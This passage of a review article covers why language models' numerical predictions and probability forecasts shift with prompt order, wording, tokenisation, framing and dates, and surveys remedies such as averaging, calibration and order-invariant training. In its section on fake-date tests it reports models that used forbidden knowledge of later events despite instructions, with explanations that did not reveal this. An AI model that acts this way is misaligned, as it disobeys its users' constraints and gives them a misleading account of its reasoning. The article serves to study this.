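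The gap between the first two columns overstates how much information the models encode but fail to write. Yuchi and colleagues trained the probe on many solved comparisons, while the model was given only one demonstration. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, which suggests that they had inferred the wrong task from that demonstration. Most of the gap disappeared once the models were also given extra training. GPT-4.1, a larger model, did well without it.

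Probes could also recover the size of individual numbers. For Mistral-7B, the median error was 2.3% in the artificial prompts and 19% in scientific papers. The 2.3% figure depends on training data that closely matches the test data. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation.

Yuchi and colleagues point out that a probe shows what the internal vectors contain, not what the model uses. They found indirect evidence that the models use this information by fine-tuning them to improve the probe's accuracy and the written answers together, which raised the average accuracy of the written answers from 91.6% to 94.8%. Chlon and colleagues provide more direct evidence for coin tosses. They copied a small part of Qwen2.5-7B's internal state from one prompt into another with a different number of ones. This recovered about 88% of the difference between the two predictions,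 while copying a random part of the same size recovered none. So the model computes and uses something close to the count of ones, which is all that a forecast that ignores order needs.

The written number can be less stable than the distribution behind it. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained probes to read Llama-2-7B's forecast of the next value in a series before it had written any digits. For values between −1 and 1, the probes predicted the mean and median of the model's possible answers with a mean squared error of 0.006 each, but the error was 0.015 for the answer from greedy decoding. The greedy answer was also the least accurate forecast of the true next value, with a mean squared error of 0.067, compared with 0.055 for the median of 100 sampled answers.

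Suppose a model predicts a price in thousands, one digit at a time, and gives "3" a 52% probability of being the first digit and "4" a 48% probability. The 52% is spread almost evenly over 300, 310, ..., 390, with 310 very slightly ahead, while the 48% is all on 400. Greedy decoding picks "3" and then "1", so the model writes 310, although 400 has about nine times the probability. If reordering the demonstrations moves three percentage points from "3" to "4", the greedy answer jumps from 310 to 400, while the distribution's mean rises only from about 371 to 373.

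Neither Piskorz and colleagues nor Yuchi and colleagues tested whether changing the order or wording of a prompt moves the model's internal estimate less than its written one. Their results make it plausible that decoding amplifies small changes, but neither group measured by how much.

### Does splitting numbers into tokens make them unstable?

Models also differ in how they divide a number into tokens. Some, such as the Qwen models, use one token per digit. Others, including newer Llama models, group up to three digits from left to right. *Benford's Curse* (2025) gives the example of 2718281.828459045, whose whole part becomes "271", "828" and "1". With this grouping, adding a digit to the end of a number can change the tokens for the digits before it. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that models are less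 accurate at arithmetic when digits are grouped from the left than when they are grouped from the right or given one token each.

How numbers are tokenized in a model's output may matter more than how they are tokenized in its input. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers, with each number written either as single digits or as one token, and varied this separately for input and output. Models that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably with either form of input. Before these models began writing the answer, probes found only its first digit in them, but probes found all three digits in models that wrote the answer as one token.

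The accuracy figures support the claim about output less clearly. In the best runs, models that read and wrote digits scored 100%, and those that read and wrote whole numbers scored 85.3%. The two mixed versions scored 98.9% and 98.6%, so changing either the input or the output to digits removed most of the errors. The models wrote their answers backwards, starting with the units, so they did not have to compute the later digits in advance. Llama-2-7B also uses one token per digit, but it writes the leading digit first, which requires some estimate of the number's size. That may be why Piskorz and colleagues could read a whole forecast from Llama-2-7B before it began to write.

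Training can overcome part of the weakness without changing the tokens. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MoMaTune*, note that raising the first decimal digit of 0.4271 by one changes its value 1,000 times as much as raising the fourth. The usual training method ignores this difference because its penalty depends on the probability the model gives the correct token, regardless of the size of the numerical error. In a small Qwen2.5 model, changing the first decimal digit moved the internal representation of a record only 2.1 times as far as changing the fourth. After further training on numerical records, with the same tokens, the ratio rose to 17.8.

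Tokenisation affects how well a model handles numbers, but it cannot be the general cause of instability. Each coin toss in Falck and colleagues' experiment was a single digit, and replacing the digits with words such as "tiger" and "hedgehog" made no important difference. The 1-to-5 ratings in the study of ten 2026 models were also single digits, yet they changed with the order of the demonstrations.

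Position encodings cannot explain every change either, because renaming "X0" to "First_Variable" can change the prediction without reordering anything. One possible explanation is that even a meaningless name has associations from training, which give the model a weak hint about the data. Researchers could test this with the method Chlon and colleagues used for coin tosses, by copying parts of the model's internal state between prompts that differ only in their variable names and checking which copied parts change the prediction.

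## Forecasts of real events expressed as probabilities

Most of the experiments so far put data or solved examples in the prompt. People also ask language models questions without including either, such as how likely a company is to declare bankruptcy this year. The model then bases its probability on its training and any information the prompt gives about the event. There are no examples to reorder, but the wording, the context and random variation between runs can still change the answer.

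### Thirty-eight prompts for the same questions

Researchers usually score probability forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) put 100 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. One question was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. The answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 others added something, such as a request to reason step by step or a remark that the forecast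 was important to the user's career. They ran each prompt once per question and model, at temperature 0.

Asking how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases improved forecasts the most, lowering the Brier score by 0.014. Asking first for the historical frequency of similar events lowered it by 0.011. Two prompts clearly made forecasts worse. Telling the model to start from a prior and update it by Bayesian reasoning raised the score by 0.030, and telling it to propose several answers and choose the best raised it by 0.033. The models' average score was about 0.216, only 0.034 better than always predicting 50%, so either of these prompts would remove most of that advantage.

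With 37 comparisons at the 5% significance level, about two would look significant by chance even if no prompt had any effect. Schoenegger and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k/37. Only the two harmful prompts remained significant. The 100-cases prompt had the third-smallest p-value, about 0.010, which is above its limit of 0.004.

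The paper's table appears to apply this correction twice. The p-value it lists as uncorrected for the 100-cases prompt, 0.128, equals the result of one correction (0.0104 × 37/3). This does not change which prompts pass. The paper also states that only two prompts differed from the control before correction, but according to its test statistics, seven did. A simpler analysis found three helpful prompts after correction. It is less reliable because it treated all the forecasts as independent, and four models' forecasts for the same question are not.

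Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that prompting has a minimal effect on forecasting accuracy, but their experiment could rule out only large effects. The standard error of each comparison was about 0.005, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of 0.01, which is nearly a third of the models' advantage over always forecasting 50%.

Their second study added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tested 18 longer prompts, including combinations of the most promising ones and prompts written by automatic tools. None improved accuracy significantly. A prompt written by expert forecasters asked the model for the odds of the event under several related conditions. It made forecasts less accurate, raising the Brier score by 0.023. Like the Bayesian prompt, it required the model to combine probabilities itself. Some systems in the next section use an ordinary program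 for that step.

### How far individual forecasts moved

A Brier score, like the MAE, can stay about the same while some forecasts rise and others fall. Schoenegger and colleagues do not give the spread of probabilities for each question in their main results, but two of their other figures put limits on it.

The first is the average distance of the forecasts from 50%, which was 13.4 percentage points with the control prompt, 17.2 with step-by-step reasoning and 19.9 with Bayesian reasoning. A forecast's distance from 50% cannot grow by more than the forecast changes, so Bayesian reasoning must have changed forecasts by at least 6.5 points on average compared with the control prompt, ignoring a few missing answers.

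The second is the standard deviation of the change in Brier score. If a new prompt changes a forecast from p to q, its score changes by

(q − o)² − (p − o)² = (q − p)(q + p − 2o)

The second factor is at most 2, so the forecast must move by at least half the change in score. When p and q are close to 50%, the factor is close to 1, so the forecast and the score change by about the same amount.

One of the 37 prompts made the same request as the control but arranged it under headings with bullet points. It changed the average Brier score by less than 0.001 in the main analysis. The standard deviation of the change was 0.101, which implies that forecasts moved by at least 5 percentage points (root mean square) and probably by about 10. Across all 37 prompts, the standard deviation ranged from 0.070 to 0.172, or very roughly 7 to 17 points of movement. Much of this movement could come from a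 few large jumps or from run-to-run noise, which cannot be measured with a single run per prompt. A user who changed only the layout could therefore expect about the same average accuracy, but not the same probability for a particular event.

### Probabilities that contradict one another

Forecasts can also be tested before the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that an event will happen and, when asked separately, a 60% probability that it will not. If the model traded at these probabilities, it would pay 0.60 for a contract that pays 1 if the event happens and 0.60 for one that pays 1 if it does not. A trader could sell the model both contracts for 1.20, pay out 1 whatever happened and keep 0.20. This riskless profit, called arbitrage, is possible only when the probabilities contradict one another.

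Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measure. They assume a market whose prices adjust as the trader buys and sells, which makes the guaranteed profit smaller. If a model gives p for an event and q for its opposite, the profit is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

The profit is 0.041 for forecasts of 60% and 60%, and 0.010 for 50% and 60%. The researchers count any profit above 0.010 as a failure. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% miss a total of 100% by ten points, just as 50% and 60% do, but their profit is 0.057.

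They applied ten such checks to eight models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning. One set of questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and the other from news articles. The table shows five of the checks. In each cell, the first figure is for the forecasting sites and the second for the news articles. The last column gives the correlation across forecasters between violation size and Brier score.

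| Check | Requirement | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of A and not-A add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as probable as A | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| And | The probability of A and B together is compatible with those of A and B | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
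| Conditional | The probability of A, times that of B given A, equals that of both | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

The paraphrase check is the most direct test of wording. OpenAI's o1-mini failed it for more than half of the pairs. Its average violation on the forecasting-site questions was 0.07, the same as if it had answered 37% to one wording and 63% to the other. Paleka and colleagues allow for noise by tolerating small differences, but they do not subtract it, so some of these failures might have occurred even with identical wording.

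Across all ten checks combined, the more consistent forecasters were generally also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Consistency can therefore be used to compare forecasters on events that are years away. However, the evidence comes from only 14 forecasters on one set of questions and 12 on the other, and several of these were the same model with a different prompt. With so few forecasters, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be chance, so the paraphrase result for news questions does not show a link between consistency and accuracy.

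Part of the link between consistency and accuracy exists because better models do better at both. The models' error rates on a test of general knowledge correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly lower than the correlations for consistency. Paleka and colleagues also tested whether making a model more consistent would improve its forecasts. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini related questions, then adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other checks. Even a forecaster that always answers 50% passes both the negation and paraphrase checks.

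### News stated as fact or as hearsay

Forecasters revise their probabilities as news arrives, and two people can describe the same news differently. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, October 2026) compared "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that", each followed by the same sentence. The prompts used everyday scenes instead of world events. Each described a photograph and asked for the probability of a statement about it, and the added sentence made that statement either more or less likely.

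Unlike a change of separator, this change is a good reason for the model's answer to differ. Suppose a statement has a 20% probability if the news is true and an 80% probability if it is false. If the news has a one-in-three chance of being true, the statement's probability is 60%. If the news becomes certain, that falls to 20%. If a report makes the news 75% likely, it falls to 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%. A forecast should therefore move less after hearsay than after certain news, but in the same direction, unless the report makes the news less likely than before.

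The next table shows results for seven of the 15 model set-ups. "Movement" is half the gap between the probability after a supporting sentence and the probability after an opposing one. The noise column gives the average difference in movement when Jhang repeated the same prompts for 20 scenes. All figures except those in the last column are in percentage points.

| Model | Movement, stated as fact | Reduction when attributed | Noise | Updates in the wrong direction, stated and attributed |
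|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 9.2%, 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 7.9%, 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.2%, 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 5.0%, 7.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 16.3%, 19.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 14.6%, 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 16.3%, 22.1% |

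For the recent commercial models in the first four rows, the average effect of the attribution is about two to three times the noise in a single comparison. For the other three models, the effect is smaller than the noise and could be detected only by averaging over more than 100 scenes. Attribution significantly reduced the movement in 13 of the 15 set-ups.

The size of the reduction is not evidence of a fault, because nobody knows how much trust an anonymous report deserves. The last column is more troubling, because attributing the sentence made more of the updates go the wrong way in all seven rows. In one extreme case, Gemma 4 26B gave a probability of 80% to a statement about two college football players in a scene. This fell to 0% when the prompt stated that the players were all ten years old, but rose to 100% when "someone said" so. Jhang suggests that the model dismissed the claim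 as incompatible with college football, but dismissing it would have left the probability at 80%. Many of the wrong-way updates were small, and noise probably explains some of them, since the earlier and later probabilities came from separate requests.

For several models, attribution also reduced the effects of supporting and opposing sentences by different amounts. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the reduction was 10% for supporting sentences and 33% for opposing ones. For OLMo-2-7B, it was two thirds for supporting sentences and zero for opposing ones.

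The form of the requested answer also mattered. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them by weight, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers that were at or below 5% or at or above 95% fell from 25.2% to 14.4%. The amount its forecasts moved after new information fell by only 2.5 points, but for OLMo-2-7B it fell by 13.7 points, or about two thirds. A request meant to produce more moderate probabilities can therefore also remove most of a small model's response to evidence.

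### The same odds as a gain or a loss

A prompt may include a probability, as when someone asks whether to accept a treatment that has a 60% chance of success. The same treatment could be described as having a 40% chance of not succeeding. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently when equivalent options are described as gains or losses. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do too.

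The study used 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and legal rights, each with success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" when asked whether the person should go ahead. The answer changed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. It switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording.

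To measure noise, Zhang and colleagues sent each prompt three times to three of the models, using 32 scenarios rewritten in a conversational style. Two answers to the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to prompts with opposite wordings, so noise can explain only about a fifth of the disagreement. Because the opposite wordings contain exactly the same information, this disagreement is much clearer evidence of instability than the hearsay result.

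The models also rated the risk of each proposal from 1 to 5, and the loss wording raised this rating by an average of only 0.285. The increase was largest, at 0.535, when the chance of success was 20%, and smallest, at 0.109, when it was 80%. So a modest shift in a model's assessment of a case may be enough to move its answer from one category to another.

Stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure in the prompt reduced the rate of changed advice from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of the noise. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself reduced the rate only to 22.8%. As in the Minnesota experiment, telling the model to ignore the difference worked only partly. Most of the scenarios have no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether the steadier advice was also better.

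### Adding news reports to the question

News reports can improve a forecast if they are relevant and reliable. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) put 150 prediction-market questions to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then repeated each question with up to ten news extracts from before it was created.

The news extracts hardly changed overall accuracy, which went from 63.7% to 62.2% averaged over the four models and six subjects. Accuracy within subjects changed much more, rising from 47% to 59% in finance and falling from 63% to 49% in entertainment. The largest changes for a single model on one subject were 28 points in each direction. Each subject had only 25 questions, so 28 points is a net change of seven answers, and with 24 combinations of model and subject, some large changes would occur by chance. The results are weak evidence that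 news generally improves forecasts about finance and worsens forecasts about entertainment.

Text that looks relevant can mislead a model. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on a given day. Without news, the model gave a 34% probability and correctly answered "no". Given headlines about record highs, it gave 54% and answered "yes". Another question asked whether applications to an academic programme called MATS would open in March. Most of the extracts given to the model were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed a correct "yes" to "no".

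The study's Brier scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures because its request for probabilities was ambiguous, which can make a model look badly calibrated even when most of its answers are right. The models answered "yes" or "no" and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. In the share-index example, "no" with 0.34 meant a 34% chance of "yes", but in an example about tariffs, "no" with 0.85 meant that the model was fairly sure of "no". The scoring formula treats every confidence as the probability of "yes". GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34.

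### Changing the date in the prompt

The forecasting studies above that scored accuracy all used events from after the models' training. Economists often want a longer record, so they ask a model to forecast past years and tell it to ignore what it knows about later events. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, checked whether models follow that instruction.

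One of their prompts gives the date as May 15, 2005, and lists the US central bank's interest rate, economic growth and inflation at the time. It asks for the interest rate a year later and tells the model not to use any other information from after May 2002. A second prompt has the same figures and restriction but gives the date as February 15, 2030. A model that followed the restriction wouldn't know what happened after either date, so its forecasts should be the same. If they differ, the model may be using its knowledge of what happened, an error called lookahead bias.

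The researchers repeated this for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and three quantities: the interest rate, inflation and growth. They drew 100 answers at temperature 0.7 for each prompt and compared the two full distributions, so run-to-run noise alone could not produce a significant difference. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed this comparison for all three quantities, even after a strict correction for the number of dates.

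The largest differences came around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. The figures for November 2008 were an interest rate of 1%, growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%. Given the real date, the models mostly interpreted these as the start of a recession and forecast lower values for all three, but given a date in 2030, they treated rising inflation as the greater danger. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations often mentioned no forbidden events, so someone reading only the answer for 2008 would have had little reason to be suspicious.

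A model might also react to the date for some other reason. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the cutoff to August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the date up to 2035. The forecasts usually changed much less than they had between the real and fake dates. The exceptions, such as Qwen3's growth forecasts, some of which depended on the season, were too small to explain the main result.

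A second version of the test sets the cutoff to the date of the forecast itself, as most economists do. A difference can then also come from context bias. This bias arises because a model has learned far more about the economy of 2008 than the three figures in the prompt, but will have no such background for a year after its training. All three models failed this test too. One of Qwen3's forecasts, dated August 2008, mentioned the fall in oil prices at the end of that year. Passing would not have proved that a model was free of either bias, since information it was not supposed to use could affect both forecasts equally. But failing is a good reason to distrust accuracy figures based on past events, because a model forecasting the future has neither the outcome nor the background.

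## Methods that reduce the instability

Users can reduce the instability when preparing the prompt, developers can reduce it by training the model, and a program can do part of the calculation. Researchers have mostly judged these methods by accuracy, so for several of them we know that errors fell but not how much more stable individual predictions became.

### Averaging over random orders

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the demonstrations several times, ask for a prediction each time and take the average. Suppose the true price of a house is t and the model predicts

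t + b + e

Here b is the part of the error that is the same for every order, and e is the deviation due to one particular order. Over all orders, e averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. If a user draws k orders independently at random, the variance of the average deviation is

Var((e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k) = kσ² / k² = σ²/k

Averaging the predictions from k example orders reduces the standard deviation from σ to σ/√k. If the standard deviation is 3 with one order, it falls to 1 with nine orders and to 0.5 with 36. Run-to-run noise shrinks at the same rate, because it is independent for each request.

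Averaging over k orders does not reduce the shared error b. The root-mean-square error is √(b² + σ²/k), so if b is 4 and σ is 3, averaging over nine orders reduces the spread by two thirds, from 3 to 1, but the root-mean-square error by only 18%, from 5 to 4.12. This fits the finding of Chlon and colleagues that averaging over 16 orders left accuracy on general-knowledge questions almost unchanged.

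Part of b may come from the wording, which all nine prompts share. A user can average out that part by varying the wording as well as the order across the prompts. If the full value of b, 4, came from random differences between wordings, the error would fall to 5/√9 = 1.67 with the same nine requests. Any error common to all wordings, such as one caused by missing information about the local market, would remain.

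Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, average whole probability distributions instead of single numbers. They want to separate the uncertainty that comes from noise in the data from the uncertainty that more examples would remove. That separation assumes exchangeable predictions, which language models don't give, so they approximate them. They shuffle the n demonstrations into L random orders σ₁ to σ_L and define the prediction as

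p(y | x, data) = (1/L) × Σₗ p(y | x, demonstrations in order σₗ)

For numerical targets, they replace this mixture with a normal distribution. The variance of a mixture is the average of the separate variances plus the variance of the separate means. If the model predicts a price of 350,000 with one example order and 370,000 with another, each with a standard deviation of 15,000, the mixture has a mean of 360,000 and a standard deviation of about 18,000. The stated uncertainty therefore includes the disagreement between the orders.

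Jayasekera and colleagues add a check based on the martingale property. They give the model an extra input, such as another house, let it generate the price, and add the pair to the demonstrations. Averaged over the generated prices, the prediction for the original house should not change, so they discard any extra input that shifts it by more than a set KL divergence. They acknowledge that a model can pass this check without being Bayesian. The procedure also takes a lot of compute because every distribution requires L requests, and they choose L mainly according to the compute available. The predictions would be exactly invariant to order only if they were averaged over all n! orders.

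Rotating the examples can be more efficient than ordering them at random. The simplified model from the discussion of causes gives the last of three sales twice the weight of each of the others. Rotating the list puts each sale last once and gives predictions of 357,500, 307,500 and 325,000, which average 330,000, the equal-weight average of the three sales. In a real model, the effect of an example depends on the whole arrangement, so rotation would cancel only part of the order effect.

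### Sorting, and asking again when the model is unsure

A program can sort the data before writing the prompt, so that the order in which they arrive doesn't affect the answer. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) describes an example of this in Clef, an open-weight model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Clef comes with code that sorts the answer options, so their original order has no effect.

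Sorting the examples requires no extra model calls, but it hides the influence of position without removing it. If a program always lists the three sales from lowest to highest price, the simplified model always predicts 357,500, which is still 27,500 above the equal-weight average. A better method is to sort the data, apply the same nine shuffles every time and average the predictions. Apart from run-to-run noise, two users with the same sales then get the same number, and that number depends less on any single arrangement.

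Nine requests per case may be too many, so it helps to know which cases need them. Zhang and colleagues asked seven models to classify 3,481 rows from ten datasets, writing each row as a bare array of values. They sent the rows again in four other formats, such as sentences or a Markdown table, and combined the five answers. For six of the seven models, this raised Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every category equal weight, by 2.0 to 6.4 points. Asking again about only the quarter of rows with the lowest confidence recovered 64% to 89% of that gain, compared with 23% to 44% for a random quarter.

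Most of the gain came from dropping the array format, which was the weakest for six of the seven models. The best of the other formats, used alone, came within 0.2 points of the combination or beat it, so a user who tests a few formats in advance may not need to combine them. For ordinary language models, the saving is also smaller than it appears, because Zhang and colleagues measured those models' confidence by drawing ten answers per row, which takes more requests than the four extra formats.

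### Contextual calibration

Averaging treats the effect of order as noise, while contextual calibration treats it as a bias that a user can measure and remove. This 2021 correction divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label when the input is "N/A". It removes the effect of order if the order changes the odds by the same factor for "N/A" as for the real input. Suppose the content of a review supports "positive" over "negative" by 2 to 1. One order of the demonstrations multiplies the odds of "positive" by 3 and another divides them by 3, so the model gives odds of 6 to 1 (86%) and 2 to 3 (40%). With "N/A", the same two orders give 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. Dividing the review's odds by the "N/A" odds gives 2 to 1 for both orders.

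The correction is exact only if an order changes the odds by the same factor for the real case as for "N/A". If the second order had divided the odds for this review by 6 but those for "N/A" by 3, the corrected odds would be 1 to 1. Order effects that vary by case may explain why large differences between orders remained in 2021, and why calibration made five-point ratings slightly less stable in the 2026 study of ordered labels. The method requires one extra request for each order and the label probabilities, which some commercial services don't return.

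Contextual calibration doesn't apply directly to prices. It assumes that a model given no information about a review should assign both labels equal probability. With no information about a house, the model should still predict something close to the average price, and dividing by the "N/A" distribution would discard the model's information about typical prices.

### Training on reordered data

Training can address the problem once, instead of in every request. An early attempt is *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024), which attributes the sensitivity to the causal mask. In prompts with ten demonstrations, moving a demonstration changed the internal vector of a given token in it far more in Llama-2-7B-chat, which has a causal mask, than in Flan-T5-XL, whose input tokens can all exchange information. The similarity between a token's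 vectors at different positions fell as low as about 0.55 in Llama-2-7B-chat but was typically above 0.90 in Flan-T5-XL.

Removing the mask from a finished model severely damages its performance, so the researchers trained small additional weights with two objectives. The first moves the vectors of an early demonstration closer to those it would have in last place, where it can receive information from all the others. A frozen copy of the model provides these target vectors. The second makes the vectors just before the output similar for different orders of the same demonstrations. Alone, the second objective would also reward a model that gave every question the same answer, but the frozen targets discourage this.

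The training needs no correct answers for the new cases. The paper reports lower order sensitivity on five benchmarks, including when the demonstrations came from a new pool or their number changed. The models were small and date from 2023, and the tasks had categories or short answers, so the result is mainly a proof of concept for numerical prediction.

A steadier model can be less accurate. In the same paper, the researchers tried 20 orders of the examples for each film rating. In 58.4% of the cases where the 13-billion-weight Llama's most common answer was right, some orders still gave a wrong answer, compared with only 6.7% for Flan-T5-XXL. But Flan-T5-XXL's most common answer was right in 36.4% of all cases, compared with 48.3% for Llama.

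In *TabXLLM*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on tables with shuffled columns. They used reinforcement learning, which makes answers that receive high rewards more probable. For each training row, they wrote the columns in four random orders and had the model generate five answers for each order. A numerical answer received a reward of 1 if it was within 10% of the true value, 0.5 if it was within 50%, and 0.1 if it was any other valid number.

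The training program compares each reward with the others for the same column order and with all 20 rewards pooled across orders. If all five answers for one order receive a reward of 0.1, comparing them only with one another gives the model nothing to learn from. The pooled comparison shows that they are poor when answers for other orders are better. Cai and colleagues gave the pooled comparison 90% of the weight.

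The result was tested on 21 numerical datasets not used in training. The figures are mean absolute errors, normalised so that they can be compared across datasets.

| Model | No examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.254 | 0.219 |
| XGBoost | – | 0.174 |
| CatBoost | – | 0.119 |
| TabPFN v2 | – | 0.112 |
| TabXLLM (8B) | 0.161 | 0.111 |

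With 32 examples, TabXLLM's error was about half that of the ordinary Qwen3-8B and level with that of the best specialised method. Shuffling does not explain all of the improvement over the other Qwen models, because they had no training on tables. A fairer comparison held the number of answers per training row at 20. Using one random column order per row, without comparing orders, gave an error 0.015 higher than the full method and an accuracy 7.8 percentage points lower on tasks with categories. Comparing several orders of the same row therefore helped more than only varying the order.

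These gains are in accuracy, and the reward does not depend on whether predictions agree across column orders. For a house worth 360,000, predictions of 325,000 and 395,000 are both within 10% and both earn the full reward, so a model's prediction could switch between them when the column order changes without reducing the reward. Cai and colleagues prove that the expected reward is the same for every column order, but their proof assumes that the model's answers have the same distribution under each order. Rewarding small differences between predictions under different orders would address stability more directly.

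### Reading the number without writing it

Even a stable internal estimate can produce an unstable answer, because the model writes the digits one at a time. One method that reduces this instability is averaging over the possible answers. If p(y) is the probability that the model writes the number y, the mean Σ y × p(y) minimises the expected squared error under the model's distribution. In the earlier example, where the greedy answer jumped from 310 to 400, this mean moved only from about 371 to 373.

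*RELISH* (2026) predicts numbers without generating digits. It leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adds a small network that takes the vectors from the second-to-last layer as input. The network starts with a learned summary vector and updates it three times, using attention to collect information from all the input tokens each time. A linear formula then turns the summary into a number. The addition has about 3.5 million weights, at most 0.04% of the size of the models it was built for.

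The test used four open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and six datasets of scores, including scores for sentence similarity and translation quality. The errors below are root-mean-square errors as a percentage of the range of true scores, averaged over models and datasets.

| Method | Uses a training set | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Written number, no demonstrations | No | 25.1 |
| Written number, 128 demonstrations | No | 22.2 |
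| Mean of several written numbers | No | 25.5 |
| Written number after fine-tuning | Yes | 18.9 |
| Fine-tuning that targets the mean directly | Yes | 15.7 |
| RELISH | Yes | 12.6 |

On a scale from 0 to 5, an error of 12.6% is 0.63 points and one of 22.2% is 1.11 points. Adding 128 demonstrations reduced the error but lowered the correlation with the true scores from 0.550 to 0.523. The models seem to have learned from the demonstrations which part of the scale to use, but the demonstrations did not seem to help them rank the cases. RELISH reached a correlation of 0.729.

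Much of RELISH's advantage over prompting comes from having a labelled training set. Its error was a third lower than that of fine-tuned models that write their answers. It also needs a fair amount of data, since fine-tuning that targets the mean did best with fewer than 256 training cases and RELISH did better with more than 512.

The main results include one measure of stability, a standard deviation of 0.2 points across three training runs, which reflects the randomness of training but not the effect of rewording the input. The method should still improve stability somewhat. Its output changes smoothly with the model's internal vectors, so rounding errors should affect only the last digits, and the prompt contains no demonstrations whose order could matter. But the vectors depend on the wording and on the position of every token, so a reworded description can still get a different number.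 Users of closed commercial models cannot apply the method because it needs access to those vectors.

The decision models that Zhang and colleagues tested also skip the writing step, and their stability has been measured directly. Renaming or reordering the answer options changed 2% to 8% of the row classifications of three such models, Jev, Clef and Kev-27B, compared with 14% to 30% for two open-weight language models. Clef and Kev-27B are further-trained versions of one of those two, Qwen3.8-27B, so the difference comes from the training and the form of the output, and in Clef's case also from the sorting.

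The improvement did not extend to changes in the layout of the data. Changing the format of the rows changed 12% to 21% of each model's decisions, and changing the order of the columns changed 15% to 23%. A fourth decision model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, gave the same answer whenever the researchers repeated a request, but reversing the options changed 23% of its classifications.

A low probability from a decision model is a useful warning that its answer may change when the table is rewritten. Among the quarter of classifications with the highest probability, only 1% to 3% changed under at least one rewrite, compared with 32% to 40% of all classifications. A high probability is much weaker evidence that an answer is right than that it is stable. Across row classification and anomaly detection, 17% to 23% of decisions were stable but wrong.

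### A formula that combines the model's judgements

A forecast often depends on several pieces of evidence, and a model that reads them all at once may weigh them differently when their order changes. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows the model one piece at a time and uses a formula to weigh the pieces.

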